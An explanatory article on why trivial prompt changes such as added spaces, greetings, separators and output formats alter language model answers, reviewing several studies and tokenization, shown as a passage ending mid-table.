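# Why trivial prompt changes alter language model answers, and what this means for retrieved text

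## What was found when a single space was added to a prompt?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's output changes when the prompt (the text sent to the model) changes but its meaning does not. In an early measurement from January 2024, Salinas and Morstatter had ChatGPT answer 11,000 classification questions, then added one space to the end of every prompt and asked again (*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*). The model changed 508 of its answers, or 4.6%. Adding the space at the start instead changed 570. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.6% without the space to 78.4% with the space at the end.

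A trivial perturbation is an edit to a prompt that changes neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it. Adding a space is about the smallest such edit. Its effect matters mainly because many systems now assemble prompts automatically, from templates and documents a search engine has just fetched, and these prompts differ between requests by far more than a space.

### From prompt to answer

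A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, or piece of text, given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that most English tokens are roughly words, often with a space attached. A space is therefore part of the model's input, like any other character.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

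p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the task is to judge a movie review, "positive" has a logit of 2.0, "negative" has 1.9, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. The logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits, is 0.1, which gives probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%. A gap of 4 would give 98.2% and 1.8%. Jurafsky and Martin also describe classification as comparing the probabilities of two possible next words.

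The software then picks a token, either by drawing one at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one, which Downey (2025), in university lecture slides, calls the simplest strategy. This second method is called greedy decoding, and users select it by setting the temperature parameter to 0. It produces "positive" whether the gap is 0.1 or 4, so a person who sees only the answer cannot tell which it was.

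The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next one from the longer sequence. The context window is all the text the model can take into account at one step, including the instructions, the question, the documents and the answer so far. In current models it can hold hundreds of thousands of words.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses that room. A program searches a collection of documents and keeps the few passages most relevant to the user's question. In some systems, another component, called a reranker, then improves their order. The program inserts the passages into the prompt with the question, and the model answers. If the question is when *The Magic Flute* premiered, a passage that gives the year 1791 is a gold passage, which means it contains the correct answer. A passage about the premiere of *Don Giovanni* would be a distractor, because it resembles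 the question but does not support the correct answer.

Jurafsky and Martin condition the probability of each answer token on the retrieved passages, the instruction, the question and the answer so far. They include every passage at every step, whether or not it is useful. Formally, adding a retrieved passage changes the prompt just as adding a space does, though the passage is much longer and usually carries information.

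### The experiment

Researchers often use language models to label data. They write a prompt, ask for output in a machine-readable format, and treat the replies as labels. Salinas and Morstatter asked whether small choices in writing the prompt change the labels.

They took 11 tasks with 1,000 items each. Eight of the tasks offer two labels:

- whether a statement about a passage is true (BoolQ)
- whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA)
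- whether a short text is funny (ColBERT)
- which of two causes or effects is more plausible (CoPA)
- whether a movie review is positive (IMDBSentiment)
- whether a tweet is sarcastic (iSarcasm)
- whether a comment is toxic (Jigsaw Toxicity)
- whether a tweet is for or against a given target (TweetStance)

GLUE Diagnostic has three labels for the logical relation between two sentences, and the reading-comprehension test RACE has four choices. Unlike the others, MathQA consists of school math problems for which the model has to write out its reasoning and finish with a number. BoolQ and RACE are already structured like a RAG prompt, with a passage and a question about it.

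The tests were run between December 1, 2023 and January 3, 2024 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in ChatGPT, at temperature 0. In August 2024, Salinas and Morstatter published a revised version of the paper that added Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All four models are old, and the rates measured on them can't be assumed to hold for newer models without new measurements.

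The paper reports 24 prompt variations. Some requested a different output format, some made a small edit, some promised the model a tip, and some were jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals and are not trivial edits. For the small edits, the baseline was a prompt that asked for the answer as a Python list, in square brackets. The table adds up the paper's counts for each task.

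| Edit to the prompt | Changed answers, of 11,000 | Changed answers without MathQA, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Space at the end | 508 (4.6%) | 332 (3.3%) |
| Space at the start | 570 (5.2%) | 396 (4.0%) |
| "Thank you." at the end | 618 (5.6%) | 453 (4.5%) |
| "Hello." at the start | 744 (6.8%) | 558 (5.6%) |
| "Howdy!" at the start | 748 (6.8%) | 562 (5.6%) |
| "Hello!" at the start | 760 (6.9%) | 573 (5.7%) |
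| Question rephrased as a command | 940 (8.5%) | 755 (7.6%) |

The table has a second column of counts because MathQA behaves differently from the other ten tasks. It accounts for 176 of the 508 changes after a trailing space, over a third of the total. Its count also varies little with the edit, ranging from 165 to 187 across the rows of the table and from 173 to 205 for the tipping prompts. On the other ten tasks, rephrasing the question changed more than twice as many answers as adding a trailing space did.

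One explanation is the length of the MathQA outputs. A written-out solution has many points where a slight disturbance can change the text that follows. Another is that some of these answers would have changed with no edit at all. Hosted models can answer identical requests differently even at temperature 0, and Salinas and Morstatter report no second run of the unchanged prompt. Their study therefore lacks a noise floor, the rate of flips (changed answers) that occurs when nothing of substance has changed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far one can compress a small decision-making model before its decisions change, measures this by rerunning the uncompressed model with the inputs grouped and ordered differently and counting the flips. Without that control, we can't tell how many of the 508 answers that differed between the two runs changed because of the space.

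### Changed answers and changed accuracy

The score can stay the same while 508 answers change because accuracy depends only on how many answers are right, so gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After an edit, 6 right answers become wrong, 6 wrong answers become right, and 5 wrong answers become different wrong answers. Seventeen answers have changed, but the model still gets 80 right. The MathQA results were very close to this example. Adding a trailing space changed 17.6% of the answers, and accuracy was 80% before and after.

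Across the whole study, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.4% of 11,000 answers, a net loss of about 22 correct answers. If all 508 changed answers had switched between right and wrong, about 265 would have gone from right to wrong and about 243 from wrong to right. The true numbers are probably somewhat lower, because in tasks with more than two possible answers, one wrong answer can replace another.

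Papers differ on whether they count those last changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares compressed models with their originals, counts a flip only when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise its flip rates on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%. Salinas and Morstatter count every changed label. Flip rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

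Which measure matters depends on how the answers are used. A trailing space is tolerable to someone measuring how well a model spots toxic comments, since accuracy on that task only fell from 91% to 90%. But if the labels determine which comments get deleted, the decision differed between the two runs for 18 comments in 1,000. *Sirius-Tiamat* treats accuracy as the weaker signal because a model can change 3% of its answers and keep its score if the changes offset each other.

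### Llama 2 and the larger edits

The added spaces had no effect on Llama 2 because the software around the model stripped spaces from both ends of the input. The model received the same text either way, so the result is not evidence that it was robust. The effect of an edit depends on all the software between the user and the model, and a developer can remove this particular source of variation with one line of code.

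Edits that the stripping did not remove had larger effects on Llama 2 than on ChatGPT. Adding "Hello." at the start changed 744 of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 4,745 from the smallest Llama model (43%), 2,333 from the 13-billion-parameter model (21%) and 1,378 from the 70-billion-parameter model (13%). Fewer answers generally changed in larger Llama models, but not with every edit. A closing "Thank you." changed slightly more answers in the 70-billion model than in the 13-billion one.

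Starting the prompt with "Hello." barely changed the smallest Llama model's overall accuracy, which went from 42% to 43%, but accuracy on some tasks changed much more. It fell from 67% to 42% on BoolQ and rose from 43% to 64% on CoLA. Some of these changes may have little to do with the model's judgment. Its baseline accuracy on the two-label humor task was 21%, far below what guessing would give on an evenly split set, which suggests that many of its replies contained no usable label.

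Adding an output format request to a prompt that had none changed more of ChatGPT's answers than any of the small edits did.

| Requested format | Changed answers, of 11,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 80% |
| Python list | 1,484 (13.5%) | 79% |
| JSON | 1,570 (14.3%) | 79% |
| YAML | 1,903 (17.3%) | 77% |
| JSON, enforced by an API setting | 2,174 (19.8%) | 73% |
| XML | 2,275 (20.7%) | 74% |
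| CSV | 2,583 (23.5%) | 73% |

These are all common notations for structured data, and none of them changes the right answer. Accuracy still changes, with most of the loss in a few tasks. With CSV, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 86% to 39%. The two JSON rows used identical prompts and differ only in a setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. With that setting on, accuracy on MathQA fell from 80% to 20%, while the other tasks barely changed. The enforced format may have kept the model from writing out the reasoning that the prompt asked for, but the authors could not see how the feature worked and leave the question open.

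Salinas and Morstatter also tried the small edits on prompts that did not specify an output format. More answers changed than when the prompt asked for a Python list, and the model more often gave no valid answer. Overall accuracy again stayed within about a point of the baseline.

In *To "Howdy," or Not to "Howdy," That Is the Question*, an article from the researchers' own institute, Cohen quotes Salinas's advice to keep prompts as simple as possible. The table supports this for ChatGPT, which scored about one point higher with no format instruction than when asked for a Python list. The advice does not hold for the largest Llama, which scored 69% when asked for JSON and 65% with no format instruction.

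### Which answers change

The authors suspected that the answers most likely to change would be those on confusing items, and they used disagreement among people as a stand-in for confusion. The toxicity task suited this test because they had kept only comments that at least 100 people had labelled. For each comment they computed the Shannon entropy of the human labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

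H = −Σ p log₂ p

With two labels, H is 1 when the annotators split evenly, about 0.29 when they split 95 to 5, and 0 when they all agree. The authors also computed H for the model's answers across prompt variations, so a comment whose label kept switching got a high value. They then correlated the annotators' H with the model's.

The authors asked whether confusing comments were the unstable ones, and answered "Not really!" If they were, the correlation between people's disagreement about a comment and changes in the model's answer would be clearly positive. For the small edits it was +0.12 with ChatGPT, +0.15 with the largest Llama, −0.04 with the middle Llama (not distinguishable from zero) and −0.23 with the smallest. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for between one and two percent of the variation. For output formats all four correlations were negative, from −0.07 to −0.23, so the comments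 people agreed on were, if anything, slightly more likely to change.

The hypothesis may still be right in another form. Comments that divide human annotators do not necessarily leave a model with a small logit gap, and Salinas and Morstatter did not examine the models' probabilities, so they could not test whether small gaps explain the changed answers. Salinas suggested a different explanation to Cohen. Greetings are common on some online forums, such as Quora, so a "Hello" might pull a model toward what it learned from those sites. The paper does not test this idea, which would not explain why a bare space has an effect.

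The researchers also tested whether different edits affect the same items. They recorded every answer as right, wrong or invalid, then mapped the prompt variations so that those with similar records lie close together. For ChatGPT, the variations with added spaces or greetings landed near the unedited prompt. The one with "Thank you." landed far away, which surprised the researchers and is odd, since it changed fewer answers than any greeting did. The map should be read with caution because it reduces 11,000 dimensions to two and does not register a change from one wrong answer to another.

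### Voting across prompts

If an answer depends on incidental features of the prompt, one remedy is to ask in several ways and take the most common answer. Salinas and Morstatter tried this within each group of variations. Across output formats, the smallest Llama's most common answer was correct 48% of the time, compared with 42 to 46% for the single formats. The middle Llama reached 59%, compared with 54 to 58%. For the largest Llama and ChatGPT, voting only matched the best single format, at 69% and 80% respectively, but this is still useful to someone who does not know in advance which format is best.

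Voting across the small edits raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 78% to 79%. The gain came from MathQA alone, where the vote scored 85% and the single prompts scored between 79 and 82%. On the other ten tasks, going by the paper's rounded figures, the vote averaged 78.1% and the single prompts between 77.7 and 78.2%. The likely reason is that wrong solutions to a math problem produce many different numbers while correct ones agree, so a handful of attempts is often enough to pick out the right number. On a two-label task, the wrong answers all agree too, so if the model mislabels a comment under nearly every wording, the vote mislabels it as well. Voting also means paying for seven answers instead of one.

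## How often do trivial changes alter answers in recent models?

Salinas and Morstatter tested models from 2023. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried a wider range of edits on newer models. They used a program to edit the questions in six well-known multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, then compared the scores. They tested two commercial models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and three versions of Meta's Llama 3.

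### Four kinds of edit

Every edit in Brittlebench is meant to be a trivial perturbation. The edits fall into four groups:

- word-level edits, such as typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, and the deletion of common words like "the" and "of"
- padding, which puts five quotation marks, spaces or newlines at each end of the text
- augmentation, which adds a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase
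- paraphrase, in which GPT-4o rewords the question by changing its vocabulary, its syntax or anything it likes

Some of these edits change the text much more than a stray space does. The typo program picks each word, and then each character, with a probability of one half. Another program inserts one to ten spaces after roughly every tenth character. The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether 2,400 edited questions from the four riskiest kinds of edit could still be answered. It found five that had lost something essential, for instance because the program had broken up the phrase "greater than". Three human experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94% of cases.

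The six tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), math (MathQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic (LogiQA). The table shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy across all six tests for four of the eight models.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% |
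| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −7.5 | −9.3 |
| Common words deleted | −4.6 | −8.3 | −5.1 | −6.2 |
| Runs of spaces in the text | −6.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 | −9.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 | −0.2 | −2.5 |
| Words split | −1.9 | −3.6 | −0.5 | −6.3 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 | −4.6 | −21.6 |
| Spaces at both ends | +1.5 | +0.8 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
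| Newlines at both ends | +1.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Persona | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 | −14.8 |
| Emotional appeal | −0.6 | −4.1 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | −1.6 | −4.8 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| New vocabulary | −0.1 | −4.8 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| New syntax | −0.4 | −5.7 | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| Free rewording | +0.1 | −4.6 | −0.2 | +3.2 |

Adding spaces at both ends is the edit closest to Salinas and Morstatter's. Both commercial models scored slightly higher with the spaces, but Qwen 3 32B lost more than five points. Typos and missing words lowered every model's score by at least four points, which Romanou and colleagues take as evidence that increasing model size does not by itself solve the problem.

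The paper's headline figures are worst cases, each showing the most harmful edit in its group. Claude's word-level loss therefore appears as 6.5 points, although spaces around punctuation lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The drop of about 21% in the abstract matches that of Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks. That model's accuracy fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. As with the smallest Llama 2, many replies probably contained no answer the scoring program could read. The program accepted only a letter between two answer tags, the format the prompt had asked for.

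Nearly all the edits lowered GPT-5's score by between three and a half and six points, though they were as different as a persona, a paraphrase and a space before a comma. Padding hardly lowered it at all. These similar drops may have a common cause other than the edits themselves, but the paper does not discuss one. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores are lower than they could have been.

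Some of the largest drops occurred when the model had to write an answer longer than one letter. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level edits lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model had copied the damaged words of the prompt into its code. One example in the paper, `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, has the right logic but cannot run. On the school math problems of GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 65% to 20%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 66%. A persona or an emotional appeal is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic by that much, so some of the gain may come from final answers that were easier for the scoring program to find.

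The effects of edits can also add up. When the researchers applied two edits in a row to MMLU questions, some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by about 45 points, and the order mattered.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Average accuracy conceals flips that cancel out, so Romanou and colleagues also followed each question through all its versions. They gave every answer a score Y of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and split the variance of these scores in two:

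Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

D stands for the question, or item, P for the version of the prompt, and E for an average. The item variance, on the left of the plus sign, is the variance of the items' average scores, where each item's score is averaged over its versions. It is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The prompt variance, on the right, is the variance of the scores across each item's versions, averaged over the items. It is zero if no edit changes whether an answer is right. The brittleness score is the prompt variance divided by the total variance.

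Suppose a model answers three items under four versions of the prompt.

| Item | Scores | Average | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three averages have a mean of 1/2, so the item variance is (1/4 + 0 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/6. The prompt variance is (0 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 1/12. They sum to 1/4, so the brittleness score is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or 1/3.

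If a better model gets item 3 right every time and performs the same on the other items, the prompt variance is still 1/12, but the item variance drops to 1/18 and the brittleness score rises to 3/5. The better model flips exactly as often as the first one. Its brittleness score is higher only because it has fewer consistent failures, which lowers the item variance. A high score can therefore reflect a test that has become easy. Romanou and colleagues interpret their results for MMLU and GPQA this way, where prompt variance made up more than half of the total variance.

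Across all six tests, prompt variance accounted for roughly half of the total variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The chance that a model gets one of two independently drawn versions of a question right and the other wrong is twice the prompt variance. A model that is right three quarters of the time has a total variance of 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.19. If prompt variance is a quarter of that total, the model gets exactly one of the two versions right about 9% of the time. If a model is right two thirds of the time and prompt variance is half of the total, this happens 22% of the time.

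Both are illustrations. The real shares are upper limits on the effect of the wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and so couldn't subtract how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. The score also depends on the edits chosen, because rougher edits would raise it for every model.

### Rankings and written reasoning

People often use such tests to decide which model is best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each test before and after each edit, and a single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. This counts any change, even two neighbors trading places. Spearman's rank correlation better shows the size of the changes. It is 1 for identical rankings, and among six models it falls to 0.94 when one pair of neighbors swaps. Spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, which amounts to one or two swaps. Padding changed the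 rankings far more, with correlations of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for newlines.

Some of these models had similar scores on the unedited questions. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B were 1.7 points apart, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. The ranking did not include Claude or GPT-5.

The researchers then compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning before its answer, using three of the more harmful edits: typos, deleted words and runs of spaces. Over 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 answers and made 1,454 correct answers wrong. But it only slightly reduced the harm from the edits, which lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning slightly lower when the question contained errors, and better-rated reasoning more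 often led to a right answer.

In the main results, the same three edits lowered Claude's scores by an average of 5.1 points, almost twice the drop in the reasoning test. Unlike the main results, the reasoning test pools all questions, so the larger tests count for more, and it leaves out questions for which the program could not extract an answer. The paper does not separate the effects of these two differences, but unreadable answers may well explain part of the larger drop.

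### One character between examples

Many prompts show the model a few worked examples before the real question, and the writer has to choose a separator to put between the examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including the newline and the hash sign, and changed nothing else. The table gives accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Gap in points | Average of all 30 |
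|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 | 49.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing parenthesis) | 16.1 | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 | 69.3% |

The "±23%" variation reported in the paper's abstract is based on gaps between the best and worst separators, so it does not mean 23 points in either direction. By changing the separator, Su and colleagues could rank any of the three smaller open models first.

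The gap between the best and worst scores depends heavily on one bad case, and trying more separators can only widen it. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 8.8 points. Its score with the question mark was four standard deviations below that average, so most separators must have done far better. The gap also varies by test. It was between 1.8 and 10.5 points for the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, but 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

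Su and colleagues used a simpler task to study what the separator does inside the model. The prompt lists pairs of keys and values, and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama 3.1 8B got between 0% and 95% right, depending on the separator. The researchers then examined the model's attention heads, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the current step. They compared the attention score of the requested key with the average score of the other keys. The requested key's score was 25% higher with a newline as separator than with a space.

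This fits the idea that a good separator helps the model find the relevant line. But the evidence comes from two separators, one task and one small model, and Su and colleagues did not alter the attention scores to see whether accuracy would change. It is unclear whether the same thing happens on MMLU.

Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%, but raised its ARC-Challenge average by only 1.5 points. Training a small Llama model on text with varied separators did not help, perhaps because the training text contained no worked examples.

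### Separators in opinion questions

Tests with right and wrong answers detect only some of the changes in a model's answers. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, asked a language model 500 questions about whether it agreed with an opinion, and let it answer in full sentences. About half of the answers agreed with the opinion when a newline separated the parts of the prompt, or when the prompt had extra whitespace. When a double bar (||) separated the parts, 92% disagreed.

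The double bar must have reversed the model's position on at least two questions in five. Random variation between runs cannot explain this, since it would change a percentage based on 500 answers by only a few points. The separators also affected the style of the answers. Hedderich and colleagues found that 23% of the answers to the double-bar prompt contained double bars. With extra whitespace, 12% of answers added a counterpoint introduced by "however", compared with 3% for the newline and 1% for the double bar.

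Other opinion questions have given much steadier results. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. The ninth did so about 90% of the time, and people about 85%. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options for a question about interest in politics, the share choosing a given option changed by 4.4 percentage points among people, by half a point or less for three of the models reported, and by about 10.6 points for Mistral. The benchmark rewards models for matching human consistency rather than exceeding it, because a model that never varies its answers is a poor stand-in for human respondents.

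### The newest models

The closest evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from a Google paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 136 simple tasks in four versions each, 544 prompts in all. A typical task is to count the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. People who tried one version of each task got it right 91% of the time. The researchers ran every prompt six times on 18 models and calculated how likely a model was to be right on one try, on at least one of four tries, and on all four. Their strictest measure requires correct answers to all four versions of a task on all four tries, 16 answers in total.

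| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All four versions, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Some decline is unavoidable when 16 answers have to be right instead of one, so how the failures are distributed matters more than the decline itself. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance of being right at least once in four tries is almost the same as the chance of being right every time, so rerunning a prompt hardly ever changes the outcome. It consistently fails a few prompts while solving other versions of the same task. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two figures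 are 31 percentage points apart, so a large part of its failures comes from run-to-run variation. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from prompts a model never solved, and half from prompts it solved only some of the time.

The strongest model thus has almost no noise, but its success still depends on which version of a task it gets. This is weaker evidence of prompt sensitivity than it seems, because the versions may differ in their correct answers as well as in names, clause order or picture layout, and one version may be harder than the others. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed, so errors are more common here than on an ordinary set of easy questions.

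A model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to mistakes in visual perception. On text-only tasks, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strictest measure, compared with 64% to 89% on tasks with images.

Reasoning helped much more here than it did in Brittlebench. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from a low to a high reasoning setting raised its score on the strictest measure from 63.1% to 80.5%. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol tasks, but by only three points on vision tasks. However, the two studies measure different things. Kelly and colleagues count the tasks a model solves every time, and that number also rises when the model gets better at the tasks overall. Romanou and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone edits the question, and that loss stayed nearly the same.

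### The objection that scoring is to blame

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change a model's performance by up to 76 points on some tasks, according to Su and colleagues. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the effect found in such studies comes from how the studies score answers.

Scoring programs tend to be rigid. Some search the reply for an exact string or count the words it shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Others pick the candidate answer to which the model gives the highest probability, without having it write a reply. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a particular format, such as "I have chosen option [choice]" in one of the study's prompts. A model that follows this instruction gives most of its probability to "I" as the first token,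 and the small probabilities left for "A" and "B" at that point may not reflect which option it would choose.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set. The templates differed in their instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, in the option labels and the way they requested a reply. The researchers first scored the answers in the usual rigid way wherever possible. They then scored them again by giving another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and having it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

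The difference was largest for Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28 (28 percentage points). With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper also reports that the judged scores varied by 0.17, but this must be a mistake, since 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can differ by at most about 0.025. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly identical results. The standard deviation also fell for an older model, Llama 2 7B, from 0.14 to 0.018.

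Rankings also became steadier. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the template still considerably affected which of these models scored higher. On a set of competition math problems, a scoring program that recognizes equivalent formulas was as steady as the judge, so the problem can also be fixed without using a model to score answers.

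### What the human ratings add

A judge model could hide real differences by grading too leniently. To rule this out, Hua and colleagues had three students rate 3,600 answers, which were the answers to 50 questions from each of the six sets under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. The ratings also show how often a question kept the same result, right or wrong, under every template.

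| Questions | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

These figures mean that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others, as judged by human readers who had no trouble with unusual formats. Among the graduate-level questions, the share was almost half. The paper nevertheless presents the figures as further proof that templates hardly matter.

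The ARC-Challenge results show how both findings can be true. When the judge scored the answers, Gemma 2's accuracy varied by only about half a point between templates. In the sample that the students rated, though, the result changed between templates for 7 of its 50 answers. Gains and losses canceled out, as they did when Salinas and Morstatter added a space.

The 27% includes every question on which even one of the 12 results differs, so the risk from changing a template once is lower. Fleiss' kappa, the paper's measure of agreement, can be used to estimate that risk. It compares the disagreement between templates with the disagreement expected by chance, which is at most 50% for right-or-wrong results. Kappa was 0.81 across all six sets, so two randomly chosen templates gave different results on at most 0.19 × 50%, or about 9.5%, of the questions. On GPQA, the limit is 16%.

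Some of these flips may have other causes. The students agreed with each other less on NarrativeQA than on most of the other sets, and a single misjudged answer can break a perfect row of 12. On MATH, the worked examples also changed with each template, which is more than a trivial change. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Salinas and Morstatter report a noise floor.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found variation. It rewrote 12,000 instructions in ten ways each and had a model grade the 132,000 resulting answers from 1 to 100. Grades varied less for instructions with a higher average grade, which the paper describes as a scaling law. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because grades that are all close to 100 have little room to differ. The rewrites also made substantial changes. Some added irrelevant stories and others made the request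 deliberately vague, so a different answer was sometimes appropriate.

### Averages and single answers

The objection largely holds for average scores. A capable model does not lose half its knowledge because a template labels the options with numbers, so when a multiple-choice score drops by tens of points, the first thing to suspect is that the scoring program misread the replies. That suspicion applies to some of the most striking results in Brittlebench, such as the small Llama model that scored below chance. It may also apply to the separator study, whose answers nobody has rescored with a judge. The losses from typos and missing words are harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.5 lost accuracy on damaged questions even when the researchers excluded every answer they could not read, although the loss was under three points.

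For single answers, the evidence offered for the objection contradicts it. Human readers found that each change of template switched up to 9% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The opinion test also counts against the objection, because the model answered in free text and a different separator still reversed many of its positions. These studies don't measure how often an edit as small as a space changes the newest models' answers. Humanity's First Exam comes closest, but its versions of a task differ by more than a space.

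A misread reply can be a real failure as well as a measurement error, because many programs that use language models read replies as rigidly as the scoring programs that Hua and colleagues criticize. If a moderation system looks for the label "toxic" in a fixed place, and a greeting in the prompt leads the model to write a full sentence instead, the toxic comment stays online even if the model understood it well.

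## Why does a space at the end of a prompt change what the model reads?

Users of language models often hear that they should not end a prompt with a space. The reason is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. A trailing space changes where the last cut falls, which can make the word the user expects next extremely unlikely.

### Building a tokenizer

Developers usually build a tokenizer with byte-pair encoding (BPE). As *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase et al., 2025) describes it, the procedure needs a sample of text and a target vocabulary size, such as 200,000 tokens. It first splits the text into chunks at the spaces, and no token may cross from one chunk into the next. It then breaks the chunks into bytes (for English, single characters), counts how often each pair of neighbors occurs, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it appears.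 If "t" and "he" are the most frequent pair at some point, BPE adds "the" to the vocabulary. It repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the target size.

By convention, tokenizers split text before a space, so the space stays with the word that follows it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are you going to finish that?* that a word's token can therefore begin with a space but never end with one. Common words often have two entries in the vocabulary, one with the space and one without. In *Practical consequences of tokenization details*, Cook gives the example of ChatGPT's tokenizer, which turns "hello world" into tokens 15339 and 1917 and "world hello" into 14957 and 24748, so the two texts share no tokens even though they contain the same words.

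A space at the very end of a prompt has no following word to join, so it becomes a token of its own.

### A proverb with and without the space

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) show the consequence in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the beginning of a well-known proverb and used greedy decoding. In the table, ␣ stands for a space.

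| | No trailing space | Trailing space |
|---|---|---|
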